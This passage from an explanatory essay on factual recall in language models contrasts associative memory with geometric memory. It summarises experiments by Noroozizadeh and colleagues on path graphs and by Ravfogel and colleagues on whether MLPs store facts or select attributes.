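The linear-memory model minimizes a squared error, which language models are not trained to do. Even for a single matrix, gradient descent doesn't weight the pairs equally. According to *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), earlier work on this case shows that token frequency and correlations between token embeddings affect how stored associations interfere. In the three-pair memory from before, if training presents the first two pairs far more often than the third, the matrix recalls those two almost exactly but returns about (−0.75, 1.25) for the third instead of (1, 1). This is still a least-squares memory, but with more weight on the frequent pairs.

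A larger departure occurs when training can also change the vectors. In the constructions that reach the best capacity, the keys are random and all the information about the facts is in the matrix. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, call this associative memory and contrast it with what they call geometric memory. With Φ(u) for the vector of an item u, the score of v as the answer to u takes one of two forms:

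- associative: Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where the vectors are arbitrary and W is a sum of outer products over the stored pairs;
- geometric: Φ(u)ᵀ Φ(v), where training has arranged the vectors so that related items lie close together.

One test of which form transformers learn used a graph in which many paths of equal length branch out from one root. The model memorized every edge, meaning every pair of neighbouring points. It was also trained on 75% of the paths to name the first point on the way from the root to the path's end. On graphs of up to 50,000 points, it was right for up to 100% of the remaining paths.

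This task is very hard with an associative memory. To get from the end of a path to its first point, the model would have to look up the previous point, then the one before it, up to ten times in a row. It gets no feedback on the intermediate steps, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the path. Models with embeddings frozen at random values failed. In the successful models, the vectors of the first and last points on a path lay closer to each other than to those of other paths, so the answer could be found in one step by picking the neighbour of the root closest to the given end point. The same arrangement appeared when the models were trained only on the edges.

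Noroozizadeh and colleagues could not explain why training prefers the geometric solution. The models had room for a lookup table, and on small graphs the table formed within two training steps, compared with about a hundred for the geometric solution. The geometric solution was also not clearly more compact. The first step of training can produce a correlation matrix, but at least on these graphs, training went on to replace it with something else.

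Noroozizadeh and colleagues themselves regard the associative view as sufficient for disjoint facts, and think the geometric view is needed only when facts depend on each other, as neighbouring edges in a graph do. Facts such as which sport an athlete plays are mostly disjoint. The group's experiments used artificial graphs and small to mid-sized models, and they consider it far from clear whether the results extend to natural language or how to tell the two forms of memory apart in a deep network.

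Geometric and associative memory are hard to tell apart because a geometric score is also an associative score with the identity matrix as W, just as every matrix is a least-squares memory for its own outputs. We therefore can't tell from the algebra which part holds the facts. An experimenter has to swap one part and see whether the facts move with it.

### Does the MLP store the facts or select them?

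Ravfogel and colleagues ran this kind of exchange on a one-layer transformer trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations, where each answer was one of the same 4,096 items. They froze the network, invented a new set of random facts and computed new subject vectors that encoded the new answers the way the old vectors had encoded the old ones. The frozen MLP answered many of the new questions correctly, so it can't have been a memory of the old facts. It had learned to pick out the attribute for a given relation from whatever the subject's vector encodes.

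This network stored the facts in its table of subject vectors. The smallest vectors in the sweep that let it store every fact had 128 numbers per subject, or eight for each of the 65,536 facts. When the experimenters froze the vectors at random values, so that the facts had to go into the other weights, the model needed at least 512 numbers per subject to learn all 16 relations. Training can therefore make the MLP work as a memory, but it tends to store the facts elsewhere when that is possible.

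Large language models have no such table for most subjects. "Space Needle" consists of several tokens, each of which also occurs in other names, so no vector represents the tower until some layer computes one. Ravfogel and colleagues accept this, and suggest that the bundle of attributes may form in the intermediate layers instead. If so, something has to write the attributes of the Space Needle at "Needle", and the MLPs that causal tracing identifies are the natural candidates. The early and middle MLPs could then work as associative memories, while later layers select among the attributes. The experiment could not have shown this split, because each of its subjects was a single token with a trainable vector.

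The errors that a model makes could help distinguish storage from selection in pretrained models. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave their network too few dimensions, 78% to 84% of its wrong answers were true of the same subject under a different relation, like giving the architect's name when asked for the city. Random guessing would produce this error 0.37% of the time. With crosstalk between keys, by contrast, wrong answers should come from other subjects. In practice the contrast is less sharp, because networks with frozen vectors that were right about 57% of the time also made 39% of their errors by giving an answer true of the same subject, compared with 84% in equally accurate networks with trainable vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues have not yet applied the test to pretrained models, where wrong answers can also come from guessing about subjects that the training text rarely mentioned.
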